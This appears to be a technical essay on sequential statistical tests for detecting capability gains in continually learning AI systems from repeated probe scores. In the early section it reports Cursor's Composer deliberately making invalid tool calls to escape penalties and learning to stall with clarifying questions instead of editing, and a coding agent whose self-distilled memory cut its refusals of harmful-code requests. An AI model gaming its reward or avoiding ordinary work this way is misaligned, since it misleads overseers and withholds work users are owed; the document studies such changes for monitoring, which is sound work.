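# Sequential change-point tests on repeated capability probe scores of a learning AI system

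## Why repeated capability scores need a test of their own

A sequential change-point test checks data that arrive one observation at a time for a lasting change in the process that produces them. After each observation, the test updates a running statistic, and it raises an alarm once that statistic gives enough evidence of such a change. The methods go back to industrial inspection in the 1940s and 1950s, when factories wanted to find out quickly that a machine had started making bad parts, without stopping the line whenever a few bad parts occurred by chance.

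An AI system that keeps learning after release poses a similar problem, because its abilities can grow between safety evaluations. An operator could rerun a small set of test tasks after each update and apply a change-point test to the sequence of scores. A lasting rise would trigger a *full assessment*, the expensive evaluation of what the system can now do. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this idea on dangerous capabilities in a continually trained model. The evidence is indirect and comes from trackers of commercial models, regression tests for software agents, medical AI, and simulations.

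### What changes after release

A language model's abilities are stored largely in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer usually trains the model, stops changing the weights, evaluates the result and releases it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) classifies departures from this routine by where the learning is stored: in the text of the current session, in an external store that later sessions can read, or in the weights. A *learning system* is an AI system whose weights or stored memory keep changing after release. This definition excludes adaptation within a single session, which is lost when the session ends.

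Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is a well-documented commercial example of a company that often changes its models' weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it updated its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version. It turns the users' responses into reward signals and uses them to adjust all the model's weights, which produces a new version, or checkpoint. It then runs the checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours, so several checkpoints can go out in a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports an even shorter cycle for Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, with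 1.5 to 2 hours between releasing a checkpoint and having the user data needed for the next update. These figures may be out of date, since Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* presents a different model, trained jointly with SpaceXAI, as the company's most capable.

Composer sometimes learned behaviour that nobody at Cursor had planned. The company at first discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, which would have sharply reduced its rate of editing if staff hadn't noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither habit is a dangerous capability, but both arose from routine updates in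 a pipeline that evaluated every checkpoint before release. Jackson and colleagues describe that evaluation as a guard against significant regressions, which makes it poorly suited to detecting unwanted gains in capability.

Stored memory can change a score just as much while the weights stay fixed. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes SimplEvo, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a robot directly. The model writes itself notes from one demonstration, then refines a second, bounded set of notes after each practice episode. Its success rate on the EBench benchmark rose from 46.7% to 81.7% with no change to the weights. The 81.7% figure is based on 510 test episodes, according to the original paper, *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026).

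Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, found a smaller effect in simulated customer service for a bank. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a memory and, after each failed attempt, the correct sequence of actions. Its success rate rose from 0.248 without memory to 0.397 with it. The agent met each task four times, so part of the gain is closer to remembering an answer than to learning a skill. The authors also work for the company that makes the memory system.

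Such changes can be sudden. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), the older model GPT-4o went from 10% to 99% on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, after it stored a reusable solution method. Changes can also be delayed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a stored item may have no effect until the system later retrieves it. An operator who tests only when the item is written to memory could miss the effect.

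### How an assessment goes out of date

An evaluation at release describes the version that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and shows only limited skill at exploiting known vulnerabilities. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them. The original capability report is now out of date, although nobody attacked CodeBot or intended the change.

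CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Wilf-Townsend (2025) observed in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. He still drew the same conclusion for regulation, that an audit before release can establish the capacities a model has at that point, but not those it later gains through use in a pharmaceutical company or a university lab.

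The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes memory from its definition of continual learning on the grounds that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This distinction is useful for planning a repair, but matters much less for judging whether last month's evaluation still holds. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil strategies from its past work over three rounds, then put those strategies in its context without changing the weights. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. These results are evidence about willingness rather than ability, but anyone relying on the earlier refusal rate would have been badly misled.

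A released model file comes with a benchmark report, a red-team review (the record of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off, all of which refer to the exact weights in that file. For this reason, *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is "loss of certification" rather than computing time.

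Pacchiardi and colleagues consider repeating the full assessment after every update ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user. *EarlyEval* (2026) compiles the measured costs of running recent models on software-engineering benchmarks: several hundred dollars for one pass of SWE-bench Verified, and more than $2,200 for one pass of SWE-bench Multimodal with the most expensive model. A five-hour cycle yields about 1,750 checkpoints a year, so running a single benchmark at every checkpoint would cost nearly $4 million a year at $2,200 per pass.

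A large lab could pay that, but it could less easily shorten the time an evaluation takes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports an evaluation in which an agent developed an app and submitted it to Apple for review. The evaluation needed five manual interventions and cost about $1,000, of which about $975 went on checking the status of the review over ten days. A more economical agent would reduce the cost, but the review would still take ten days, and a five-hour cycle produces 48 checkpoints in that time.

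### The parts of an alarm

The practical alternative is to take a much smaller measurement much more often, and to run the full assessment only when that measurement changes. A *probe set* is a fixed group of test tasks for one capability, small enough to rerun often. One pass of the system through the probe set is a *run*, and each run gives one score.

The example used throughout is a probe set of 50 fixed tasks. The operator runs it once a day, and the system gets one attempt at each task. The system normally passes an average of 10 tasks per run (20%), and the operator wants to detect a rise to an average of 15 (30%). Individual scores will vary around these averages even when nothing has changed.

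The *baseline* is the score distribution that the operator treats as normal and compares later runs against. Here it is the scatter of scores around 10. The baseline must be chosen more carefully if the system normally improves steadily. The *change point* is the moment when the score distribution changes. The operator never observes it directly and has to infer it from scores that vary even without a change.

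Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion paper written for *The American Statistician*, puts the alarm in a general form that covers nearly every method in this field:

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b}

Here Z_t is the score from run t. W_t is a detection statistic, a number computed from all the scores up to and including run t. The constant b is the *alarm threshold*. The symbol "inf" means the smallest t that meets the condition, so τ is the first run at which the statistic passes the threshold. Mathematicians call τ a stopping time because an observer can tell at every run whether to stop, using only the scores so far. Designing a test means choosing W_t and b.

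In Xie's simplest model, scores follow a distribution F_0 before an unknown time κ and a different distribution F_1 after it. In the example, F_0 is the distribution of daily scores at a 20% pass rate and F_1 is the distribution at 30%. Xie adds that for language models the more relevant change may be in how each score depends on earlier ones, and that behaviour may keep changing after the initial change. A system with memory could easily show both patterns. The paper argues for this kind of monitoring and offers a framework for it, but reports no experiment.

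Two quantities describe how well such a rule works. The first is the *mean time to false alarm*, where a *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the capability has not changed by the amount that matters. It is the average number of runs before an alarm when nothing has changed, and statisticians call it the in-control average run length. The second is the *detection delay*, the number of runs, or the time, between a change and its alarm. If κ is the last run before the change, the delay is τ − κ runs. An operator wants a long mean time to false alarm and a short detection delay, but for any given statistic, raising b lengthens both.

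### What goes wrong with a 5% test every day

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level is designed to have a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. That guarantee covers only one look at the data. Applying the test to each day's score, which is the obvious approach, adds another chance of a false alarm every day.

Suppose nothing has changed and the looks are independent of one another. Each look stays quiet with probability 0.95, and all of 30 looks stay quiet with probability 0.95^30, which is about 0.21. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month of daily runs is therefore

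1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79,

or about 79%. The mean time to false alarm is 1/0.05, or 20 runs. An operator who ran the probe set on every checkpoint of a five-hour cycle would get a false alarm about every four days, each one calling for a full assessment that could take longer than that to finish.

Repeated tests that share data are not independent, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would with independent tests, but they still accumulate. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, studied this problem in smartphone monitoring of psychiatric patients, where false alarms wear out the people who have to respond to them. They simulated a single stream of data with no change in it and tested it every day at an unadjusted 5% threshold, reusing overlapping stretches of data. At least one false alarm occurred in 18%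 of 7-day windows and 31% of 14-day windows, compared with the 30% and 51% expected from independent tests. The rate still rises as the window lengthens, which is a problem for a learning system because its monitoring has no fixed end.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of looks, which must be known in advance. In open-ended monitoring, it isn't. Martin and colleagues used the length of a moving window instead, and found the correction too strict. They allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm in any 14 days. With Bonferroni, the false alarm rate was only 11%, and the test detected a shift of half a standard deviation in 35% of the simulated series. With a threshold they calibrated by simulating unchanged data, the false alarm rate was 22% and the test detected the shift in 48%.

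The same problem is worse in the 50-task example. For simplicity, this calculation treats the attempts as independent, each with a 20% chance of passing. Scores are whole numbers, so the lowest alarm threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm per run under 5% is 16 passes. This threshold gives a 3.1% chance of a false alarm on each run, but still a 61% chance of at least one over 30 runs. To keep the 30-run chance below 5% by Bonferroni, the operator must raise the threshold to 20 passes. False alarms then occur about once in three years of daily runs, but a system whose pass rate has risen to 30% reaches 20 passes on only 8.5% of days, so detection takes about 12 runs on average.

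This daily rule sets W_t in the stopping time equal to Z_t, the latest score, and ignores earlier scores. Suppose five days bring 14, 15, 16, 13 and 15 passes. None of these scores is near 20, but together they make 73 passes in 250 attempts. A 20% pass rate would give about 50, and chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in a thousand tries. Adding up the scores therefore recovers evidence that the daily rule discards. However, the operator doesn't know when the change occurred, and so doesn't know on which day to start adding.

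## How noisy a single probe score is

The false-alarm rates for the 50-task probe set assume that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. Under those assumptions, an average score of 20% has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, or nearly three tasks. A real probe set breaks both assumptions. Differences in task difficulty make the standard deviation smaller than this figure, while a slow server or a change of hardware can make it larger by affecting many tasks in the same run. An operator who misjudges the standard deviation will set the alarm threshold too high or too low.

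### Where the variation comes from

Much of the recent work on this question builds on Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. Each task i has its own long-run pass rate p_i for the system under test. If N tasks get one attempt each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

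Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w) / N

Here σ_b² is the variance of the pass rates across the pool, and μ_w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single attempt. The first part comes from the choice of tasks, since another draw might have been easier. The second arises because a language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

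For agents, which take many steps per task, the second part can be large. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional software, and on one expense-reimbursement task an agent built on a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Runs can still differ when the model's temperature is set to zero, so that it should always pick the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two temperature-zero attempts at the same coding task that matched for 93 tokens and then diverged by a few words. One attempt searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Tiny numerical differences in how servers process requests can cause such a split. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the behaviour being measured.

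When an operator reruns the same tasks, only the second part of the variance moves the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that luck in choosing the questions doesn't contribute to the fluctuations in a training curve, which plots a model's score on a fixed benchmark as training proceeds. For a probe set, that luck adds a constant offset to the score. The offset affects how well the score represents the capability, but it can't cause a false alarm unless the operator changes the tasks.

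### The arithmetic for a fixed probe set

If the system makes R independent attempts at each of N fixed tasks in a run, the variance of the run's score is

Var(score) = μ_w / (N × R)

Suppose that 30 of the 50 tasks are almost out of reach and pass 2% of the time, 12 pass 30% of the time, and 8 pass 72.5% of the time. The expected number of passes is 0.6 + 3.6 + 5.8 = 10, so the average is still 20%. The variance of the number of passes is

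30 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 12 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 8 × 0.725 × 0.275 ≈ 4.70,

compared with 50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 8 for equally hard tasks. The standard deviation falls from 2.8 tasks to 2.2, or from 5.7 points to 4.3. It falls because p(1 − p) is largest at a pass rate of 50% and close to zero at either end, so a task that the system nearly always fails adds almost nothing to the noise.

A threshold of 16 passes gave a false alarm on 3.1% of runs when the tasks were equally hard, but does so on only 0.6% with this mixture. The operator could lower the threshold to 15 and still have a false alarm on only 2.0% of runs.

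The rest of the variance is now in σ_b², which causes no problem as long as the tasks stay the same. If the operator replaced all 50 tasks with a fresh draw from the same pool, the score would shift permanently, up or down, by an amount with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, about half the 10-point rise the operator is looking for.

Real benchmarks can be even more polarised than this example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with five attempts per problem at a low temperature. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. They also computed the error bar by treating all 495 attempts as independent and equally hard. For the typical model, this error bar was about twice as wide as it should be for reruns of the same 99 problems, and about half as wide as it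 should be for new problems of the same kind. The first error is the one that matters for monitoring, because an operator who overestimates the noise will set the threshold too high and detect changes late. Zhou and colleagues warn that their figures depend on the low temperature and on a benchmark with few problems of medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited attempts at each task would narrow the error bar for the typical model's ability on new problems by only 14%. On a fixed probe set, however, four attempts at each task halve the sampling noise. One attempt at each of 200 similar tasks would also halve it and would cover more of the capability, but the tasks would take more work to write.

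The best measurements for agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran three open-weight models, each in two agent programs and at two temperatures, ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of a full run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a 50-task set of the same kind would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 to 5.7 points, a range that includes the 4.3 points in the worked example.

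They also calculated how many runs a conventional comparison of two agents needs to detect a real difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent. For the worked example, the same formula gives three runs of each version to detect a 10-point rise and 12 to detect a 5-point rise.

Scores on very small sets are noisier still. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has only 30 problems, so each problem moves the score by 3.3 points. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points after averaging 16, 32 and 64 attempts per problem, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 6 or 7 points for a single attempt per problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues,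 2025) gives higher figures, of 5 to 15 points across 20 random seeds on small mathematics sets. Independent attempts at 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the top of that range is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

### Effects shared by a whole run

Miller's formula treats attempts at different tasks as independent, which they aren't if something about the run affects many tasks together. Suppose a provider shortens the time limit for one day and the agent runs out of time on a fifth of its tasks. A hundred attempts that day would give a precise estimate of the agent's score under the shorter limit, but not of its score on a normal day.

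A simple way to include this is to add a random amount u_t to every task's pass rate in run t, with variance σ_u². The variance of the score becomes approximately

Var(score) = σ_u² + μ_w / (N × R)

The number of attempts R divides only the second term. With the mixed probe set and a run effect whose standard deviation is 3 points, the figures are:

| Attempts per task in one run | Sampling noise alone | With a 3-point run effect |
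|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 4 | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 16 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |

Going from 16 attempts to 100 takes more than six times as much compute and barely reduces the noise. Spreading attempts over several runs works better if each run has its own independent effect. Four attempts per task on one day give a score with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Making one attempt per task on each of four days and averaging the scores lowers this to 2.6 points, but takes three more days. Averaging over days does not remove a lasting shift, such as one caused by a new grader, updated test software or leaked tasks.

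The clearest evidence of how large run effects can be comes from deliberate changes to the testing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of the same Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work in a command-line environment, under six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain, because many tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Very generous limits also let the agent try methods that were impossible under stricter ones, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

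The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces two coding models, also attributes "large swings in single-trial scores" to infrastructure limits and describes patching some tasks that relied on rate-limited outside servers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same small models on five computing clusters and found score differences of up to 8 points on the 2024 AIME, although some of that gap is probably sampling noise because the test has only 30 problems.

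These differences between set-ups add run-to-run noise only if the set-up changes from one run to the next, so an operator can remove much of this noise by fixing the hardware, memory limits and time limits. An outside evaluator who reaches the model through a provider's servers has less control. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but did not measure the effect.

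In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of the older model GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a 14-point swing from peak to trough. They suspect server load is the cause but did not test this.

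There are good reasons to doubt that the rhythm is so strong. The paper tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at its own 5% threshold, so about four would have passed by chance, and six did. Testing a score every day creates the same problem. The overall spread also leaves little room for a shared effect of any kind. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so averages of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points, and the paper's figures imply about 8.3.

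The agent runs of Bjarnason and colleagues don't show a large run effect either. One of their noisiest configurations averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, close to the 1.9 points that independent attempts at 500 equally hard tasks would give. The 3 points in the table therefore illustrate what a run effect would do, and a carefully controlled set-up may well have a smaller one.

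These studies all tested fixed models, so none of them covers the shared variation that learning adds. Each update changes the weights or memory used for every task, so scores on many tasks can shift together. Wang notes that sampling seeds affect each question separately, but training seeds don't, because one set of trained weights answers all the questions. A checkpoint may be slightly better than its neighbours and lose the advantage in the next update. More attempts on that checkpoint will measure its advantage more accurately, but finding out whether it lasts requires testing later checkpoints.

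An operator can estimate σ_u² by taking the variance of the scores over a series of baseline runs and subtracting the sampling part, μ_w/(N × R). Estimating μ_w takes at least two attempts per task with the system unchanged, but not many full runs, because each task provides its own estimate of the noise. In a simulated example by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the task-by-task estimate had about 500 times less variance than an estimate from the five overall scores.

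The shared part is much harder to estimate because each run provides only one value of it. With 30 daily runs, an estimate of the total variance is typically off by about a quarter. The mixed probe set has a variance of 18.8 squared points without the 3-point run effect and 27.8 with it, so an operator could easily miss the difference in a month of baseline data. If the operator misses it, a threshold of 16 passes gives false alarms on roughly 2% of runs, about three times as often as planned.

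### Error bars when passes are few

The usual way to turn a standard deviation into an error bar or a threshold is to assume that scores are normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption for averages over many independent tasks, and Miller recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of 100-question evaluations with known true pass rates, error bars meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

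The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%. If a system passes none of 50 tasks, the standard formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives an error of zero, even though 50 failures don't rule out a small chance of passing. With one pass in 50, it gives a 95% interval from −1.9% to 5.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution or the Wilson interval, which gives 0% to 7.1% for no passes and 0.4% to 10.5% for one. Both still treat tasks as equally hard, so they will usually be too wide for a fixed set of tasks of mixed difficulty.

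Dangerous-capability probe scores are likely to start near zero, where the normal approximation distorts alarm thresholds even more than error bars. If a probe has 50 tasks that each pass 2% of the time, the average is one pass per run and the standard deviation is 0.99. A common rule in industrial monitoring raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here means four or more passes. Under a normal distribution, a result beyond that limit would occur about once in 740 runs, but the true chance of four or more passes is 1.8%, or about once in 56 runs. The distribution has a long upper tail because the number of passes can't fall below zero but can occasionally rise well above one.

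This problem is easy to fix when attempts are independent. The operator can calculate the exact probability of every possible score from the tasks' pass rates, as in the earlier 0.6% and 2.0% figures, or simulate many runs in which the system doesn't change and set the threshold from the results. Both methods depend on good estimates of the pass rates. Some tests based on betting need no model of the noise.

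### Comparing versions task by task

Using the same tasks for two versions of a system makes the comparison more precise, because tasks that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. According to Miller, this reduces the variance of the difference between the two scores by 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B)/N, where the covariance Cov(x_A, x_B) measures how closely the versions' pass rates agree from task to task. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 8.0 points with a fresh set of mixed tasks for each version, and 6.1 points with the same set for both and no run effect. When the tasks are the same, comparing totals gives the same difference in average score as comparing individual tasks, but the error bar should be the smaller one from the task-by-task comparison.

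Pairing works especially well with repeated attempts. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With an unpaired analysis and one attempt per problem, two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

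Scores on individual tasks can also reveal changes that the total hides. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two pairs of small open-weight models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each model made ten attempts at the same 2,000 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli tested whether each question's pass rate had changed using the reliable change index from clinical psychology, which divides the change by its estimated standard error. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

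Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points between the Llama versions and 2.8 points between the Qwen versions. But Qwen 3 was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. For Llama, 11.0% of the questions improved and 10.3% got worse. Losses outnumbered gains in physics for Llama 3.1 and in law for Qwen 3. More than half the questions in each comparison could show no change because both versions always passed or always failed them.

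These counts call for caution, particularly for Llama. The index uses one standard error for all the questions in a pair, although the result of ten attempts is far noisier at a 50% pass rate than at 2%. At the stated Llama cut-off, a change of two passes out of ten counts as reliable, but a question whose true pass rate stayed at 50% would show at least that much change about half the time. The paper also gives two different figures, 44.7% and 62.1%, for the share of Llama questions that changed, excluding those always passed or always failed.

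The Qwen result is better supported, because the median change among its reliably changed questions was 0.9. A question does not go from nearly always failing to nearly always passing by luck. The number of losses did not exceed what Cacioli obtained by shuffling the version labels, but that test is weak evidence about whether the losses were real, because shuffling can turn a gain into a loss but does not alter the size of the change.

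Cacioli also evaluated the Llama update using one attempt per question at temperature zero. This method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had not changed reliably according to the ten-attempt comparison. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. For example, a question whose pass rate rises from 10% to 40% will usually fail a single attempt both before and after the update.

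A flat total on a probe set can therefore hide a real gain in one part of a capability if another part gets worse. Tasks that the system almost never passes are much more useful for finding such a gain than tasks it always passes, which can't improve. In the mixed probe set, the 30 hardest tasks together average 0.6 passes per run. Four passes among them would happen by chance in only about 0.3% of runs, yet they would raise the total from 10 to about 13, which is well within its ordinary variation.

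## The sequential probability ratio test: deciding about one version with few attempts

One run of 50 tasks is often too noisy to show whether a version's pass rate is still 20% or has risen to 30%. An operator who sees 13 passes can collect more attempts, but needs a rule for when to stop. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) provides one, the sequential probability ratio test. The operator checks the results as they arrive and stops once they clearly favour one rate, so clear cases end early. The test applies to a single version and assumes that its pass rate stays the same until the test ends.

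### Adding up the evidence

The operator first states two hypotheses. Here H₀ is a pass rate of 20% and H₁ is a pass rate of 30%. After each attempt, the operator adds the *log-likelihood ratio* to a running sum. This is the natural logarithm of how much more probable the result is under H₁ than under H₀:

- a pass adds ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405
- a fail adds ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134

A pass moves the sum three times as far as a fail because passes are the rarer result under both hypotheses. If the attempts are independent, the sum is the log-likelihood ratio of the sequence so far.

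The test has an upper and a lower boundary, which are 2.89 and −2.25 in this example. The operator concludes that the pass rate has risen if the sum reaches the upper boundary, and that it has not if the sum reaches the lower one. While the sum is between the two, the operator makes another attempt. The sum can reach the upper boundary in as few as eight attempts, if all of them pass, and the lower boundary in as few as 17, if all of them fail.

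An operator can also update the sum once per run. A run with x passes in 50 adds 0.539x − 6.68, so a score of 10 adds −1.29 and a score of 15 adds 1.41. For the earlier daily scores of 14, 15, 16, 13 and 15, a sum that starts on the first day is 0.9, 2.3 and 4.2 after the first three days, so the test raises an alarm on the third day.

### Where the boundaries come from

The boundaries depend on two error rates that the operator chooses. The first, α, is the chance of concluding that the pass rate has risen when it is still 20%. The second, β, is the chance of concluding that it has not risen when it is 30%. The example uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.10.

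Let B be the likelihood ratio at the upper boundary, before taking the logarithm. Every sequence of results that ends there is at least B times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to 1 − β under H₁ and to α under H₀, so 1 − β ≥ Bα. If A is the ratio at the lower boundary, the same reasoning gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, derives both inequalities in full. Treating them as equalities gives Wald's boundaries:

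upper: ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

lower: ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

They are approximate because the sum usually jumps a little past a boundary instead of landing on it. This changes the error rates only slightly. With these boundaries, the inequalities limit the chance of a false alarm to 1/18, or 5.6%, and the chance of a miss to 10.5%.

### How many attempts the test needs

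The number of attempts varies between tests, but Wald's equation gives its approximate average. The equation states that the average final value of the sum equals the average change per attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts. The final value is close to one of the two boundaries, and α and β determine how often the test ends at each.

At a pass rate of 30%, the average change per attempt is

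0.30 × 0.405 − 0.70 × 0.134 ≈ 0.0282

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the 30% distribution from the 20% distribution, and it measures how much information an attempt gives, on average, in favour of H₁ when H₁ is true. At a pass rate of 20%, the sum falls by an average of 0.0257 per attempt. The expected numbers of attempts are therefore

- if the rate is 20%: (0.95 × 2.25 − 0.05 × 2.89) / 0.0257 ≈ 78
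- if the rate is 30%: (0.90 × 2.89 − 0.10 × 2.25) / 0.0282 ≈ 84

A conventional test, which fixes the number of attempts in advance, needs about 155 attempts for the same error rates. Estimating the pass rate takes even more, about 246 attempts for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points around 20%.

The information per attempt depends heavily on the size of the rise. A rise from 20% to 25% gives only 0.0074 per attempt, so the test needs about 320 attempts on average, while a rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.105 and needs about 23. A rise from 2% to 12% gives 0.120, more than four times as much as a rise from 20% to 30%, because passes are so rare at the lower starting rate. This should help with dangerous-capability probes, whose scores are likely to start near zero.

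Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer attempts on average than the sequential probability ratio test when the true pass rate is the one in H₀ or the one in H₁. The theorem requires that attempts be independent with the same chance of passing, and that each hypothesis specify one exact distribution. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test in many cases needs at least 50% fewer attempts on average than a fixed-size test.

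Stopping early makes the observed pass rate misleading. A test that ends after eight straight passes has an observed rate of 100%, although the true rate is probably far lower. Coad notes that estimates that are normally unbiased become biased when the data determine when to stop. An operator who needs to know the size of the rise should therefore measure it with fresh attempts, which can come from the full assessment.

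### When the pass rate lies between the hypotheses

A learning system has no reason to move exactly from 20% to 30%. Wald's approximations also give the behaviour of the test at other pass rates:

| True pass rate | Chance of concluding "risen" | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2% | 43 |
| 20% | 5% | 78 |
| 23% | 23% | 110 |
| 25% | 47% | 120 |
| 30% | 90% | 84 |
| 35% | 99% | 51 |

The test works well outside the range from 20% to 30%. Inside it, the evidence is ambiguous, so the sum takes longer to cross a boundary, and which one it crosses depends partly on chance. At 25%, the two verdicts are about equally likely. That may be acceptable if the operator doesn't mind which verdict a 25% system gets, but an operator who wants to catch a rise to 25% must set H₁ to 25% and run more attempts.

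In this example, the sequential test takes fewer attempts on average than the fixed-size test, even at the true pass rate where it is slowest. This no longer holds with much stricter error rates. If α and β are both 0.001, a fixed-size test needs about 700 attempts, while the sequential test averages about 880 at a true pass rate just under 25%. J. Kiefer and L. Weiss posed the problem of minimising this worst-case average. Gary Lorden's solution, which is close to optimal when the error rates are very small, runs two one-sided tests at once. One tests H₀ against a pass rate in the middle, the other tests H₁ against the same rate, and the operator accepts the result of whichever test rejects its hypothesis first. An operator can also cap the number of attempts and accept that some tests will be inconclusive.

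### Why attempts on fixed tasks are not independent draws

The calculations so far assume that every attempt has the same chance of passing, but in the mixed probe set that chance ranges from 2% for the 30 hardest tasks to 72.5% for the 8 easiest.

The order of the tasks can lead to an all-clear or an alarm that gives no evidence about whether the system has changed. If the operator runs the hardest tasks first, the first 17 attempts all fail with probability 0.98¹⁷, or 71%, and the test gives the all-clear before the operator tries any of the easier tasks. If the operator starts with the easiest tasks, the first eight attempts all pass 7.6% of the time and raise an alarm, which alone exceeds the 5% limit on false alarms.

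We can solve this problem by choosing each attempt's task at random from all 50, with repeats allowed. Each attempt then has the same 20% chance of passing under H₀, and the attempts are independent as long as nothing else connects them. Shuffling the 50 tasks and using each one once is nearly as good.

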